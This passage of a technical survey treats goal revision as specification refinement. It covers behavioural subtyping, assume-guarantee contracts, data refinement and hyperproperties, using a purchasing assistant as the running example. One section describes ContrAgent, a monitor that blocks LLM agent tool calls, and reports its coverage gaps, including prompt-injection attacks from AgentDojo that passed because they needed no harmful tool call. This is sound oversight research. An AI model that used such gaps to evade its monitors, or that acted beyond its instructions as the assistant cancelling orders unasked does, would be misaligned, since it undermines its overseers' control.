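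The weaker version is reasonable when nobody who relies on the old specification can observe the new methods' effects. A program that uses an object only as a bag will never call *swap_top*, so the method's effects don't matter unless the program can also reach the object in some other way. It can do so through aliasing, where one object has two names, say x with the declared type T and y with the declared type S. The program can then call a new method through y and change what it later reads through x. Liskov and Wing report that Dhara and Leavens can accept a mutable pair as a subtype of an immutable one because they rule out aliasing between objects of related types.

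The same thing happens when several users share an object, even if there is no aliasing within any one program. In Liskov and Wing's example, one user sets up a directory of bags, and a second user puts a stack in it. The second user knows it is a stack and calls *swap_top*, while the first continues to treat it as a bag. The company's order list is shared in this way, since the office manager reads it under the old goal and her colleague cancels orders under the new one.

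Weak subtyping is even harder to justify for an agent, because an agent chooses some of its own actions. A bag's user is safe from *swap_top* if no one calls it, but the assistant might cancel an order without being asked, perhaps after finding a cheaper desk. The manager could then lose the order even if she were the assistant's only user and had never heard of cancellation. The company should use the strong version unless the new action affects only records that no one reads under the old goal.

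### Relying on the old specification alone

Liskov and Wing gave only informal arguments that their definitions meet their requirement. Leavens and Naumann (2015) later made part of the case exact in *Behavioral Subtyping, Specification Inheritance, And Modular Reasoning*. They proved that behavioural subtyping is necessary and sufficient for supertype abstraction to be valid. Supertype abstraction is the practice of reasoning about a method call from the specification of the object's declared type, whatever its actual subtype.

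Sufficiency means that anything proved from the old specification still holds when new subtypes appear, including ones nobody anticipated. The guarantee covers only what the specification states. Leavens and Naumann, in *An Illustrated Guide to the Model Theory of Supertype Abstraction and Behavioral Subtyping*, specify a set of integers whose *add* method must leave the new element in the set and must not make the set smaller. They implement the set as an interval. Adding 10 to the interval from 3 to 5 produces the interval from 3 to 10, so 6, 7, 8 and 9 enter the set as well. This satisfies the specification, though few people would expect it.

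Refinement is necessary for every conclusion drawn from the supertype's specification to hold for the subtype. If a subtype's method does not refine the supertype's method, then the specification of the supertype's method is itself a conclusion that is false for the subtype, by the same argument as for sets of behaviours.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- The specifications are jointly feasible. Otherwise no correct implementation would exist, and the reasoning would count as valid even without behavioural subtyping.
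- Every method meets its own specification, which for the assistant needs a separate proof.
- The language is statically typed, which ensures that an object really belongs to a subtype of its declared type.
- The program is sequential, so nothing else runs at the same time.

The condition in the theorem also compares only methods that the supertype already has, so it places no restriction on *cancel*, and the cancellation revision satisfies it. This is consistent with Liskov and Wing. In a sequential program, a proof covers each call in turn, and the specification of *cancel* shows that any call to it removes an order. The office manager has no such list of calls, because other people and the assistant itself may act between the moment she reads the order list and the day the desk should arrive. Only a history constraint covers that interval.

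Instead of checking each new version against the old requirements, developers can make it inherit them automatically. The Java Modeling Language (JML), a notation for specifying Java programs, does this for method specifications, invariants and history constraints, according to the manual chapter *Specification Inheritance*. A subtype can add requirements but cannot drop any. The combined specification may be impossible to implement, as Leavens and Naumann show with a method that must return both the lowest and the highest element of an interval. The cancellation revision would have the same problem, because *cancel* would have to remove an order that the inherited constraint requires it to keep. The company would then have to give up the new action or openly loosen the old goal.

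## Assume-guarantee contracts and goals that depend on their surroundings

The purchasing assistant takes its prices from a list that the company's finance department maintains. If the department doesn't keep the list up to date, a supplier may charge €520 for a desk listed at €290, and the assistant will overspend even though it followed the list. A precondition can require the list to be up to date when a request arrives, but the assistant depends on finance, suppliers and other software for as long as it runs. An assume-guarantee contract states what a component may assume about its environment and what it guarantees when the assumption holds.

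Engineers developed these contracts for industries such as aerospace and car making, where manufacturers assemble subsystems bought from suppliers. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, report that this arrangement had contributed to errors that surfaced only during integration, causing delays and extra cost. A contract for each subsystem is meant to settle in advance who is responsible for what.

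### Environments, implementations and saturation

A contract is a pair (A, G) of sets of behaviours. A behaviour now includes what the environment does as well as what the component does, for example "the list is three days old and the assistant pays €400". A contains the behaviours that meet the assumption, and G contains those that meet the guarantee. The environment E and the component M are also sets of behaviours:

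- E is an environment of the contract if E ⊆ A.
- M is an implementation of the contract if M ∩ A ⊆ G.

An implementation may do anything when the assumption is false, so the condition on M is equivalent to M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of all behaviours outside A. Replacing G with G ∪ ¬A is called saturation. It doesn't change the contract's environments or implementations, and the guarantee becomes "if the assumption holds, then G".

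Suppose the assistant may assume that the price list is at most a week old, and two people write down its guarantee:

- G₁: no order costs more than €500.
- G₂: if the list is at most a week old, no order costs more than €500.

With the same assumption, both versions have the same implementations, but the behaviour "the list is ten days old and the assistant pays €600" is in G₂ and not in G₁. Someone who compared the two sets directly would conclude that replacing G₁ with G₂ loosens the goal, although the assistant's obligations haven't changed. Saturating G₁ adds every behaviour in which the list is more than a week old, which makes the two guarantees identical.

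### A lower cap that needs a fresher price list

Let C = (A, G) be the old contract and C' = (A', G') the revised one, both saturated. C' refines C if

A ⊆ A' and G' ⊆ G

The revised goal C' may assume no more than the old goal C, and it must guarantee at least as much. The condition on assumptions is analogous to weakening a precondition. Together, the two conditions ensure that C' accepts all the environments that C accepts, and that any component that implements C' also implements C. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) builds saturation into the definition by comparing G' ∪ ¬A' with G ∪ ¬A, so the test also works for unsaturated contracts.

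The company now lowers the cap from €500 to €300. In the same edit, it changes the assumption from a price list at most a week old to a list updated today. The rules about suppliers stay the same, so the saturated guarantees differ only in what the assistant may spend:

| Age of the price list | Old goal permits | Revised goal permits |
|---|---|---|
| Updated today | orders up to €500 | orders up to €300 |
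| Three days old | orders up to €500 | orders at any price |
| Ten days old | orders at any price | orders at any price |

The revision is not a refinement. A three-day-old list meets the old assumption but not the new one, so A ⊆ A' fails. G' ⊆ G also fails, because the behaviour "the list is three days old and the assistant pays €520" is in G' but not in G. The company loses the old guarantee whenever the list is out of date but no more than a week old. In those cases, the old goal required the assistant to check the desk's current price or decline if it couldn't be sure of staying within €500, while the revised goal lets it trust the listed €290 and pay whatever the supplier charges.

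A reviewer who looked only at the caps would probably approve the change, because the unsaturated guarantee "at most €300" is a subset of "at most €500".

It also matters who must ensure that the assumption holds. In *OCRA*, a paper about a tool that checks contract refinement, Cimatti, Dorigatti and Tonetta contrast two interpretations. Many verification methods treat an assumption as the "if" part of an implication, so when it is false, the component doesn't have to guarantee anything. In contract-based design, the environment has a duty to meet the assumption, and a component whose environment does not meet it is in the wrong system. Under the second interpretation, the revised contract gives the finance department a new duty to update the list every day, and someone has to tell the department.

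### Keeping both promises

The company could avoid the loss by applying the €300 cap to lists up to a week old. That would be a refinement, but the assistant might have to decline many requests because it could not be sure of the current price. The company could instead keep the old contract and add the revised one to it. The conjunction of two saturated contracts is

C ∧ C' = (A ∪ A', G ∩ G')

For the assistant, A ∪ A' is the assumption that the list is at most a week old. G ∩ G' limits orders to €300 if the list is from today and to €500 if it is up to a week old. The conjunction refines both contracts, and any contract that refines both also refines the conjunction.

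Engineers use conjunction to combine different requirements on one component. The 2007 paper by Benveniste and colleagues describes a control unit whose output passes through a monitoring unit. One contract covers normal operation and assumes that the control unit has not failed. Another rules out a dangerous output and assumes that the monitoring unit has not failed. Their conjunction assumes only that at least one of the units has not failed, and each guarantee applies when its own assumption holds.

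As in the refinement calculus, a revision can pass the refinement test and still be impossible to carry out. A contract is consistent if it has an implementation and compatible if it has an environment. A saturated contract is therefore consistent when G is nonempty and compatible when A is nonempty. The contract that assumes nothing and has an empty guarantee is the counterpart of the miracle. Refinement can only add environments, so it preserves compatibility, but it can remove every implementation, so consistency needs a separate check.

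The consistency check is weaker than the feasibility check for specification statements. The merged goal requires the assistant both to decline unlisted items and not to decline them. Its guarantee is not empty, because it still contains all the acceptable behaviours for listed items, so the contract counts as consistent even though no assistant can answer a request for an unlisted item without violating the goal. Cimatti and colleagues also require a component to be receptive, meaning that it has a matching step for every input the environment may send. No assistant can be receptive and satisfy the merged goal if employees may request unlisted items.

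### Refining one part of a larger system

The finance department can have a contract too. Suppose it may assume that suppliers report price changes on time, and it guarantees that the list is at most a week old. Let C₁ be the assistant's old contract and C₂ the department's, both saturated. Their parallel composition describes the two working together:

- G = G₁ ∩ G₂
- A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

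The assumption has a second part because each component is part of the other's environment. If suppliers report on time, either the list is at most a week old and both assumptions hold, or finance has broken its own guarantee. The composite assumption includes both cases. Outsiders need to ensure only that suppliers report on time, because finance's guarantee satisfies the assistant's assumption. The composition therefore refines the system-level contract that if suppliers report price changes on time, no order costs more than €500.

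Now replace C₁ with some refinement C₁' = (A₁', G₁') and leave finance as it is.

1. Since G₁' ⊆ G₁, the new composite guarantee G₁' ∩ G₂ is a subset of the old one.
2. Since A₁ ⊆ A₁', the set A₁' ∩ A₂ contains A₁ ∩ A₂. By step 1, ¬(G₁' ∩ G₂) contains ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂). So the new composite assumption contains the old one.

The new composition refines the old one, so by transitivity it still refines the system-level contract. Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger (2014), in *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design*, prove this for contract theories in general and call it independent implementability. The assistant's developers can refine its contract without knowing how finance maintains the list, and finance can revise its procedures in the same way.

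The price-list revision lacks this protection, and with finance's present contract it breaks the system-level contract. Suppose suppliers report on time and finance updates the list weekly, as promised. The list is three days old when the assistant pays €520 for the desk. Neither component has broken its contract, but the company has exceeded its €500 limit.

The company can still adopt the revision if finance also changes its contract to guarantee a list updated today whenever suppliers report on time. Together, the two revised contracts ensure that no order costs more than €300 if suppliers report on time, so they refine the system-level contract. Refining every component's contract is enough to preserve the system-level contract, but it isn't always necessary. The two revisions must take effect together, or the assistant will work from a weekly list under a contract that assumes a daily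 one.

*The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) gives a formula that makes the test exact when the rest of the system is fixed. The quotient of a system-level contract by one component's contract is the least demanding contract the missing component could have. A revised assistant preserves the system-level contract exactly when its contract refines the quotient. The quotient's assumption is that the system-level assumption holds and that the other component keeps its guarantee. While finance promises a weekly update, the assistant must therefore work with a list up to a week old, so the price-list revision fails. If finance promises a daily update, the assistant may assume a list from today, and the revision passes. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) applies the quotient to delegation, where one part of a system hands work to another.

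### Checking refinement on an aircraft power system

A person can compare two contracts by eye if they fit in a table with a few rows. Engineers usually write larger contracts in linear temporal logic, a notation for describing sequences of states with operators such as "always" and "eventually". To check refinement, a program has to show that the old assumption implies the new one and that the new guarantee implies the old one. The work can grow very quickly with the size of the formulas, and composing many contracts produces long formulas even when each contract is short.

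To reduce this work, Iannopollo, Nuzzo and colleagues (2014), in *Library-Based Scalable Refinement Checking for Contract-Based Design*, reuse refinements that have already been proved. Their library contains simple contracts and lists which groups of detailed contracts refine each one. To check a system against a requirement, their algorithm first replaces as many groups as it can with the simpler contracts. If the simplified system refines the requirement, so does the detailed one, by transitivity. If the check fails, the detailed system may still refine the requirement, because the simplification may have removed a necessary detail. The algorithm then restores detail, starting with the contracts that share variables with the requirement, and checks again. In the worst case, it has to check the full original system.

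They tested the method on a controller that opens and closes switches in an aircraft's electric power system so that the loads keep their power when generators or rectifiers fail. The library had 17 contracts and 9 refinement assertions, which took 1.55 seconds to verify. The controller's contract had 46 variables, and its simplest version had 12. Checking 13 requirements took 123.1 seconds with the library and 638.82 seconds without it, a speedup of about five times. The paper reports speedups of up to two orders of magnitude, but that figure applies to only seven of the requirements. Two others ran about ten times as fast, and the remaining four took about as long with the library as without it. On a larger version of the power system with 66 variables, the library cut the total from 8,371 to 1,724 seconds, also about five times as fast.

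The gain depends on having a suitable library, and the single case study doesn't show how often one would be available. An organisation that repeatedly revises related goals could build one by saving each refinement it proves for use in later checks.

### ContrAgent: contracts over tool calls

A language-model agent acts on other systems through tool calls, which are requests to run a program, such as one that searches a database or issues a refund. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a monitor that checks these calls against assume-guarantee contracts. The contracts use a version of linear temporal logic for finite sequences, since an agent's session ends.

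The formulas combine simple tests that need no language model, such as whether the agent has called a given tool, how often it has done so, or whether an amount is within a limit. The assumption may test only things outside the agent's control, including user input, tool results and the agent's permissions. The guarantee may also test the agent's own actions. In one example, the agent must get approval before it issues a refund, and no refund may exceed $42. If an agent with approval proposes a refund of $50, the monitor detects the violation before the refund tool runs.

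After each event, ContrAgent reports whether each contract's assumption has permanently failed, its guarantee has permanently failed, or neither has happened yet. By default, it blocks a call that would break a guarantee and gives the agent the reason, but a contract can instead redirect the call or refer it to a person. ContrAgent can also withhold a tool result that breaks an assumption. In the purchasing case, if the assistant's contract assumes a price list updated today, ContrAgent could withhold one that is three days old.

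Safety and liveness guarantees need different treatment. For a safety guarantee such as a refund limit, the monitor can block a refund above the limit as soon as the agent proposes it. For a liveness guarantee such as a confirmation after every refund, ContrAgent keeps the requirement pending, reminds the agent at the end of the session, and records a failure if the session closes without the confirmation.

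Before using a library of contracts, the system checks each contract for consistency and compatibility, then looks for conflicts between them. The conflict check tests whether some session could meet all the assumptions and guarantees at once. It would miss the contradictory rules about unlisted items, because a session in which nobody requests such an item satisfies both rules.

Only one of the paper's four experiments blocked calls while the agents were working. It used SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in which written procedures permit some requests and forbid others. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the averages over seven domains were:

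| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedures in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model that judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker agent, the share of forbidden tasks blocked stayed at 98% with ContrAgent but fell to 45% when the procedures were only in the agent's instructions. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from many models, however, the contracts caught only about 75%. They attribute the misses to gaps in the contracts' coverage, because giving the monitor perfect information about whether the forbidden action had succeeded raised the share caught by only 0.3 percentage points.

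They also replayed recorded attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in emails and other tool results. Across 22 models, contracts written without knowledge of the attacks cut the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks that got through, 82% involved no harmful tool call, so a monitor of tool calls could not have stopped them. The contracts' lists of legitimate recipients came from each task's reference solution, and a company would need another source for that information. A replay cannot show what an agent would have tried after being blocked.

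On 571 records from the R-Judge benchmark, ContrAgent identified 87% of the unsafe ones, and 97% of the records it flagged were unsafe. The last experiment, on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, shows how much the number of violations depends on which rules the contracts include. Claude 3.7, an older Anthropic model, reached the correct final result on all four attempts in 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. In every one of those tasks, it broke a rule on at least one attempt, mainly a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, Claude 3.7 completed 59%, 26% and 19% of the tasks in the three domains with no violation on any attempt.

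### Monitoring a contract and proving refinement

ContrAgent checks one session at a time against the contracts it has, whereas a refinement proof compares two contracts over all behaviours. Suppose the company has a record of the assistant paying €520 for the desk when the price list was three days old. Given this record, ContrAgent would correctly report a violation by the assistant under the old contract and a failure of the environment, not the assistant, under the revised one. If the company had loaded only the revised contract, the monitor's report would not show that the old one covered this case.

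The company could discover the difference by running both contracts side by side, but only after a session with a list of the wrong age. Xiao and colleagues leave the refinement of contracts across agents to future work. A solver could in principle compare two versions of a goal, much as solvers already compare permission policies, because both versions would use the same fixed set of tests.

The monitor can also help enforce a revised goal that refines the old one. If ContrAgent blocks every call that would break the revised guarantee, the assistant's tool calls satisfy the old guarantee too. This holds only for safety guarantees that the monitor's tests can express, and only if the surrounding software reports every call accurately. No monitor can make the assistant answer a request it ignores until the session ends.

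## Revised goals that use new concepts

The old purchasing goal limits the company to paying €500 for an item, tax included. Suppose the finance department rewrites this goal in the terms its accounts use, capping the net price, before tax, at €450. With a 20% tax, a desk with a net price of €450 costs the company €540. The new goal permits that order and the old one forbids it, so the new goal does not refine the old one, even though its cap is a smaller number.

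The two inequalities alone aren't enough to find this counterexample, because they are about different quantities. Comparing them requires knowing which net prices correspond to which gross prices. Here the gross price is 1.2 times the net price. A rule like this, which matches states in one vocabulary to states in another, is an abstraction relation. Liskov and Wing's function from stacks to bags is an abstraction relation that gives each new state exactly one old counterpart.

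### Data refinement and forward simulation

Programmers often write a program with convenient data, such as a set, and later replace it with data that a computer handles efficiently, such as an array. This replacement is called data refinement. Morgan and Gardiner (1990), in *Data Refinement by Calculation*, show how to calculate the new specification from the old one. Let a be the old variables, c the new ones and AI the abstraction relation between them. Then

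a:[pre, post] becomes c:[(∃a. AI ∧ pre), (∃a. AI ∧ post)]

The new postcondition is true of a new state if some corresponding old state satisfies the old postcondition, and the precondition works the same way. With g for the gross price and n for the net price, the old cap becomes

∃g. (g = 1.2n ∧ g ≤ 500), which is the same as n ≤ 416.66…

So a net cap of €416 would have kept the company within its old limit. Morgan and Gardiner also prove that the calculated specification is as permissive as possible, since any program that data-refines the old specification also refines the new one. At this tax rate, no net cap above €416.66 is a refinement.

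For goals that govern a series of actions, the usual method is forward simulation, which compares the goals one step at a time. It has two conditions:

1. Every state in which the new goal lets the system start corresponds to some state in which the old goal lets it start.
2. Suppose that new state t corresponds to old state s, and that the new goal permits a step from t to t'. Then t' corresponds to some old state s' such that either the old goal permits the step from s to s', or s' is the same as s.

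Suppose the old goal keeps a running total G of what the company has paid, and each order may add at most €500. The new goal keeps a net total N, and each order may add at most €450. The relation is G = 1.2N. Both totals start at zero, so the first condition holds. If the first order raises N to €450, G must be €540, which exceeds the old goal's €500 limit, so the second condition fails. With a net cap of €400 per order, an order adds at most €480 to G, and both conditions hold.

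When both conditions hold, one can build an old behaviour step by step to match any behaviour that the new goal permits, so the old goal's safety properties carry over. Liveness needs a separate argument, because the second condition allows the old state to stay the same forever while the new system keeps working.

A badly chosen relation can make the proof worthless. Morgan and Gardiner discuss the relation "false", under which no state corresponds to any other. It satisfies their rules, but the resulting program has no possible starting state, so it is another miracle.

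### Refinement mappings and hidden state

Abadi and Lamport use a refinement mapping, a function from new states to old ones. It must leave the externally visible part of each state unchanged, map starting states to starting states, and map each permitted step to a permitted step or to no change. It must also map every permitted behaviour to one that meets the old specification's remaining requirements, usually those about liveness. Only this last condition concerns whole behaviours, so most of the proof is about single states and steps.

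If a refinement mapping exists, the new specification refines the old one. But it may do so even without a mapping, because the two specifications can keep different internal records. *Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) describes a system that receives integers and displays their average so far. One specification stores every number received, while another stores only their count and sum. Both display the same averages, so each refines the other. But no refinement mapping can recover the stored numbers from the count and sum, since two numbers with a sum of 1 could be 3 and −2 or 0 and 1.

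Adding a history variable to the second specification solves this problem. The variable records each number as it arrives, without affecting what the system does, so the mapping can read the list from it. Forward simulation doesn't need the variable in this case, because a relation can link one count and sum to every list that has them.

Other cases require information about the future. Suppose the old goal has the assistant decide immediately whether to order an item and announce its decision an hour later. The new goal lets it spend that hour collecting offers and decide at the end. Employees see the same behaviour either way. But after half an hour the new assistant is undecided, while the old one would already have decided. Whether the mapping picks "ordering" or "declining", it will be wrong whenever the assistant goes on to choose the other. A prophecy variable solves this by giving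 the mapping a prediction of the decision. Every possible decision must be available as a prediction, so that adding the variable doesn't rule out any visible behaviour.

Abadi and Lamport prove that history and prophecy variables are always enough if the specifications meet three technical conditions. One of these is that the old specification allows only finitely many internal explanations for any finite stretch of visible behaviour. Lamport and Merz found the original prophecy variables hard to use and never managed to define one for a realistic example. Their newer version, which predicts which of several actions will happen next, is easier to work with. Failing to find a mapping therefore doesn't show that a revision permits anything new. A visible behaviour that only the new goal permits, such as the €540 order, does show this.

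A prover may relate internal records in any way that makes the proof work, but doesn't have this freedom with visible quantities. Suppose the tax rate varies between 0% and 20%, so a net price of €450 could correspond to any gross price from €450 to €540. Forward simulation requires only some corresponding old state, so the prover could choose €450 every time, and finance's revision would pass even though the company might pay €540. Abadi and Lamport avoid this problem by translating the visible states into a shared vocabulary before comparing them, though the translation has to be correct.

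### From the description to the world

Whether the tax is really 20% depends on tax law and suppliers' invoices, and a proof about the two goals cannot settle it. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, state claims of this kind as separate premises. In their design, an AI agent must attach a formal proof to each tool call, showing that the call respects the contract, and a program checks the proof before running the call. The contract's clauses, C, apply to a recorded state s, such as a ledger. What the parties care about is a condition, Safe, on the world w. The relation ρ(w, s) holds when s is a valid description of w. For the clauses to protect anything in the world, two further things must be true:

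- Fidelity: the recorded state remains a valid description as the system runs and the world changes.
- Adequacy: ρ(w, s) ∧ C(s) ⇒ Safe(w).

Finance's revision fails on adequacy. The recorded net price of €450 satisfies the clause, but the record is also correct in a world where the company pays €540. Adequacy must hold in every world the record could describe, so the revision also fails when the tax rate varies, although it could have passed a forward simulation.

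Ciliberto and colleagues show how to meet both conditions for a payment budget B that includes fees. Before the software asks a payment provider to authorise a payment, it enters a spending limit in its ledger. The relation ρ holds when the amount charged is at most the limit the provider has issued, and that limit is at most the one in the ledger. The clause keeps the sum of the ledger's limits within B, so the total charged is also within B. This works only if the provider rejects charges above the limit it has issued. If the provider tolerates a small excess, the ledger has to include it.

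The concept of adequacy comes from requirements engineering, the study of how to work out and state what a system should achieve. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out the underlying framework in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). A requirement describes what people want to be true in the system's environment, domain knowledge describes what is true there anyway, and a specification describes what the machine must do. The specification and domain knowledge must together imply the requirement. In Zave's summary of the paper's view, requirements are only about the environment.

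Suppose the requirement is that the company pays at most €500, and the specification caps the net amount at €410. With a 20% tax the company pays at most €492, so the specification satisfies the requirement. If the government then raises the tax to 25%, the company could pay up to €512.50. Every step of the old proof is still valid, but the domain knowledge it relied on is now false, even though nobody has revised the goal. The company must therefore recheck its goals when the facts behind them change, as well as when someone edits them.

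The terms also need an agreed meaning. Zave and Jackson call this a designation, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* defines as an informal description of what a basic formal term means in the environment. For example, somebody has to say whether "net price" includes delivery. If finance excludes delivery and suppliers charge €30 for it, the company could pay €522 for a €410 desk even at the old tax rate.

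Ciliberto and colleagues checked their theorems with a proof assistant but have not evaluated whether people can write adequate contracts in practice. They acknowledge that Safe may itself leave out something the parties wanted. Their example is a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require the dates to match.

### Effects that neither goal mentions

A specification restricts only what it mentions. As Lamport and Merz explain, the specification of a clock that displays the hour should not rule out an alarm or a radio, so it permits behaviours in which everything except the hour display takes any value. A revision can therefore pass the refinement test while some unmentioned effect gets much worse.

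Suppose the assistant has been buying desks from a local supplier for €480 each, tax included. Finance introduces a net cap of €350, which is €420 with tax. The local desk is now too expensive, so the assistant orders a €400 desk that arrives by air freight, and delivery emissions rise from 10 kg of carbon dioxide to 200 kg. The new goal refines the old one because the old goal also permitted the air-freighted desk. The assistant had no reason to choose that desk until the revision ruled out the local one, which it preferred.

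Adding emissions to the vocabulary doesn't change the result, since the old goal permitted any amount. The adequacy condition can expose the problem. If Safe limits emissions to 20 kg per delivery, neither goal is adequate, and the company learns that its original goal was already missing a limit. But somebody has to think of emissions first. The parties may not benefit from doing so, and Ciliberto and colleagues note that an agreement can serve the people who make it while harming others.

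### Carrying a utility function to a new model

Finance knew the formula that connected its two vocabularies, but an agent that replaces its whole model of the world may not have one. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this problem an ontological crisis. The agent's goal refers to things in its old model, and the new model may not contain them. For example, an agent might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can no longer tell directly which states meet the goal.

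De Blanc represents a goal as a utility function U, which assigns a number to each state of the old model. He then looks for a map φ that assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state t is the average utility of its possible counterparts:

U'(t) = Σₛ φ(s | t) U(s)

To find φ, he also introduces a map in the opposite direction and asks how well each model can reproduce the other's predictions. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there, and translating that result back should give nearly the same prediction as the new model. The same should hold in reverse, and the two models should predict similar sensor readings. A search program adjusts both maps to minimise the total mismatch, calculated using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

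He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right and can sense only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, φ matched each end with the corresponding old end, the second cell with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. The middle cell was split almost evenly between the old second and third cells. The right end kept a utility of 1 and every other cell had 0, so the agent still aims for the right end, as most people would expect.

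No exact forward simulation that preserves the agent's moves and sensor readings could link these two models. Starting from the left end, three moves to the right reach the right end of the old corridor but only the fourth cell of the new one. The old model was wrong about this, and a simulation proof cannot succeed when the new model contradicts the old one in this way. De Blanc's method still produces a usable goal despite the mismatch, but it does not guarantee that what the agent now does was permitted before.

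Averaging can also make a prohibition ambiguous. Suppose the old goal had been to stay out of the third cell, with a utility of 0 there and 1 everywhere else. The middle cell of the new corridor would have a utility of about 0.5, which leaves it unclear whether the agent may enter. A simulation proof would require a definite answer, which whoever wrote the abstraction relation would have to supply.

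The method can also choose the wrong match. De Blanc requires φ to match two models exactly if they have identical structure, whatever their states are called. If the assistant's sensors showed only the number on the price tag, a model of net prices could have the same structure as a model of gross prices. The method would then match €450 net with €450 gross and miss the tax. If the sensors also showed the amount leaving the company's account, the readings would favour matching €450 net with €540 gross.

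De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states and fixed sensors and actions, and it is too slow for large ones. It also requires the programmers to understand the starting model well enough to assign utilities by hand, which they may not if an agent learned the model itself.

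## Properties that refinement does not preserve

A correct refinement preserves every trace property of the old goal, but it can lose properties that cannot be judged from a single behaviour. After such a revision, the assistant may stop buying anything, its choice of supplier may reveal a confidential budget, or a manager may no longer be able to stop an order.

### Refinement by doing nothing

An assistant that declines every request refines the original purchasing goal, because that goal allowed it to decline any request. To rule out this vacuous refinement, the company has to state usefulness as an obligation.

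CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a notation for systems that interact through shared events, can express such obligations. Suppose that after a request the next event is either *order* or *decline*, and that each happens only if the assistant and the employee both take part. CSP's simplest model describes a process by its traces, the finite sequences of events it can perform. An assistant that accepts a request and then freezes has only two traces, the empty one and ⟨request⟩. The old goal has both, so the frozen assistant counts as a refinement of it. Bolton and Lowe (2005) explain in *A hierarchy of failures-based models* that the finer stable failures model also compares the events each process may refuse after a trace.

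A failure is a pair (s, X), where s is a trace and X is a set of events, such that after s the process may settle in a state where it refuses every event in X, even if its environment is ready for all of them. A new process refines an old one if every trace and failure of the new process is also a trace or failure of the old one. Brookes, Hoare and Roscoe, who introduced failures, order processes by this inclusion, from less to more deterministic. A revision may therefore remove refusals but not add any.

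Now take two versions of the old goal. In one, the assistant chooses between ordering and declining. In the other, it must be ready for both, and the employee chooses. Both versions have the same traces, so the simplest model cannot tell them apart, but they differ in what the assistant may refuse:

| Revised assistant, after a request | What it refuses | If the old goal let the assistant choose | If the old goal let the employee choose |
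|---|---|---|---|
| Freezes | {order, decline} | fails | fails |
| Always declines | {order} | passes | fails |
| Is ready for both | neither | passes | passes |

The assistant that always declines still satisfies the weaker version, because that version already let it refuse to order. The company can use failures to specify an obligation to buy, but if it leaves the obligation out, checking failures will not add it.

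Stable failures also cannot reveal internal work that never ends, because they record refusals only in states where the process has finished its internal work. An assistant that compares suppliers forever never reaches such a state after the request, so it has no refusals to check and passes against both versions. The failures-divergences model detects such behaviour by also recording the traces after which internal work may never end, and it does not allow a revision to add any.

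### A choice of supplier that reveals the budget

Suppose the old goal lets the assistant order from either of two approved suppliers, Alder and Birch, whatever the department's confidential budget. The revised goal uses Alder for high budgets and Birch for low ones. Writing each behaviour as a budget and a supplier:

S = {(high, Alder), (high, Birch), (low, Alder), (low, Birch)}

S' = {(high, Alder), (low, Birch)}

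S' is a subset of S, so the new goal refines the old. But a sales representative at Alder who knows the new rule learns from any order that the budget is high. The old goal permitted both behaviours in S', so the leak comes from removing (low, Alder). While that behaviour was allowed, an order left the representative unsure of the budget.

Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox. *The Shadow Knows* (Morgan, 2007) gives a small example. An observer can see the variable v but not the variable h, and both take values from a set T. The program v :∈ T sets v to any value in T and reveals nothing about h. The program v := h copies h into v, so the observer learns the secret. Under the ordinary rules, the second program refines the first because the value of h is one that v could have taken.

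*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains which properties refinement can break. A system with the set of behaviours T satisfies a trace property P if T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty **H** is a set of sets of behaviours, and the system satisfies it if T ∈ **H**. Every trace property P is equivalent to the hyperproperty made up of all subsets of P. Some hyperproperties, however, contain a set but not all of its subsets, so a refinement that replaces T with a subset can break them.

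One example is generalised noninterference, a secrecy requirement for systems that make unpredictable choices. For any behaviours t₁ and t₂ of the system, there must be a behaviour t₃ with the secret inputs of t₁ and the public events of t₂. If t₁ is (high, Alder) and t₂ is (low, Birch), then t₃ must be (high, Birch). That behaviour is in S but not in S', so the revision breaks the requirement.

Refinement does preserve observational determinism, a stricter secrecy requirement under which any two behaviours that look the same to an outsider at the start must continue to look the same. Removing behaviours cannot create a pair that violates this, so every subset of an acceptable set is also acceptable. S does not meet the requirement, because two identical-looking requests can go to different suppliers. The company could meet it by making public information determine the supplier, for example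 by buying all desks from Alder and all chairs from Birch.

Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement preserves exactly those hyperproperties that are closed under subsets. These include all safety hyperproperties, for which a finite set of partial behaviours is enough to show an irreparable violation. Two partial behaviours are enough for observational determinism, so it can be turned into an ordinary safety property of two copies of the assistant running side by side. The proof must show that the two copies, given the same request but different budgets, never order from different suppliers. Clarkson and Schneider prove that a similar reduction works whenever the number of behaviours needed to show a violation has a fixed limit.

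Besides secrecy, "Goal Revision as Specification Refinement" considers the requirement that the mean response time over all executions is at most one second. Suppose a system can respond in 0.5 or 1.3 seconds, with a mean of 0.9. A revision that removes the faster response raises the mean to 1.3 seconds, which violates the requirement. If the one-second limit applied to each execution separately, it would be a trace property and refinement would preserve it, but the original system would not meet it.

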